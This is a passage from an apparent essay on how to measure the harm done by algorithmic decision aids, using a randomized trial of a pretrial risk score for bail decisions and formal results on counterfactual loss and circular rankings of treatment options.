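But the trial does show whether the score changes the *number* of these mistakes. Everyone who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond either gets one or gets unnecessary bail. Because the court assigned the score essentially at random, such people should make up the same share of both groups. So if successful releases rise by one percentage point, unnecessary bail must fall by one point.

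In Imai and colleagues' counts, the share of people who got a signature bond and committed no new crime was 52.4% without the score and 53.1% with it, so unnecessary bail fell by about 0.7 points. Releases followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Changes this small could easily be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in either kind of mistake.

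The score seems to have influenced the judge without making the decisions more accurate. According to the counts in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, when the recommendation was cash bail, the judge required it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. When the recommendation was a signature bond, the judge required cash bail in 15% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 11% after seeing it.

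Following every recommendation automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions. The same was true of recommendations from Llama 3, a language model now far behind the best ones. These analyses cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report to the county.

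### Why the human's mistakes count

Straitouri and colleagues count an expert's error as harm by the system if the expert would have been right without it. The bail studies count any change in the judge's mistakes as an effect of the score. In both approaches, the causal chain continues through the human's decision.

When we evaluate an algorithm, we should count the harm that passes through the human's decision. A county deciding whether to give judges a risk score needs to know how they will use it, just as a shopkeeper deciding whether to sell petrol needs to consider what the buyer will do. If we excluded every route through another agent's decision, the score's direct harm would be 0 even if it recommended releasing the most dangerous people and the judge always complied. Testing the accuracy of the recommendations is not enough either, because a judge may ignore good advice or follow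 bad advice.

But we can't tell from the result whom to blame. Suppose a score leads to ten more unnecessary bail decisions. The designers may have made an error that no judge could have noticed, or the score may have been sound and the judge misread it. The effect of providing the score is the same in both cases. The comparison also leaves out mistakes that the score did not affect, for which the judge may be to blame.

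People can also be blamed for a system that does more good than harm. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) call poor decisions attributable to using AI "counterfactual misses". They argue that these misses may have especially bad consequences for whoever decided to deploy the system, while good decisions attributable to it may bring that person little credit. Using the system can therefore be worthwhile for the people it is meant to help but a poor choice for the official who approves it. Hindsight bias makes the misses seem more common than they are.

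### Why a trial cannot show who was harmed

The score had little average effect on crime, but it may still have caused some crimes and prevented others. New crimes occurred in 28.0% of cases without the score and 27.3% with it. If we ignore sampling error, the score might have prevented crimes in 0.7% of cases and caused none, or it might have prevented crimes in 28.0% of cases and caused crimes in 27.3%. The crime rates fit both possibilities because each person was in only one group.

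Taking the judge's decision into account narrows the range. Under Imai and colleagues' assumptions, the score can cause a crime only by making the judge more lenient. In any such case, the person would have got cash bail and committed no new crime without the score. Both were true of 19.6% of people in the group without the score, so the score can have caused a crime in at most that share of cases.

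We could get a single figure by assuming that the score never makes the judge more lenient, and so caused no crimes. Like monotonicity in the picture study, this is an assumption about how the human responds, but here the evidence is against it, since the judge seems to have required less bail after seeing a recommendation for a signature bond.

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, work out which kinds of harm an experiment can measure. Suppose a judge can release people, supervise them or detain them. Detention harms someone unnecessarily if they would not have committed a crime under supervision. To estimate how often this happens, we need only know how people behave under supervision. Release harms the public if a person commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. That depends on how the same person would behave both when released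 and when supervised, and we cannot observe both in any experiment.

Koch and Imai prove that this distinction holds generally. If options are assigned as if at random given the recorded facts, a trial can identify the average loss only if the loss is a sum of terms, each depending on the outcome of only one option. When there are only two possible outcomes, every loss can be written this way under a monotonicity assumption.

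They also prove that with only two options, any loss of this form ranks them the same way as some ordinary loss based only on what actually happens. A county choosing between showing the score and withholding it therefore gains nothing from a counterfactual measure that the trial can identify without further assumptions. Changing the ranking would require assumptions about how individuals would have behaved.

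Comparing more than two options in pairs can produce a circular ranking. Sawant and Stensrud give a hypothetical example in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, using treatments for latent tuberculosis. At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet between two thirds and five sixths would do worse on weak antibiotics than untreated. A hospital that kept switching to whichever treatment was at least as likely to help as to harm could end up with one that harms most patients compared with no treatment. The same could happen to a hospital choosing among three diagnostic systems.

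Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utility, which is equal for all three treatments in their example and can never produce circular preferences. Koch and Imai instead avoid circular preferences by defining the loss over all the options at once, and they report a proof that the resulting preferences are coherent.
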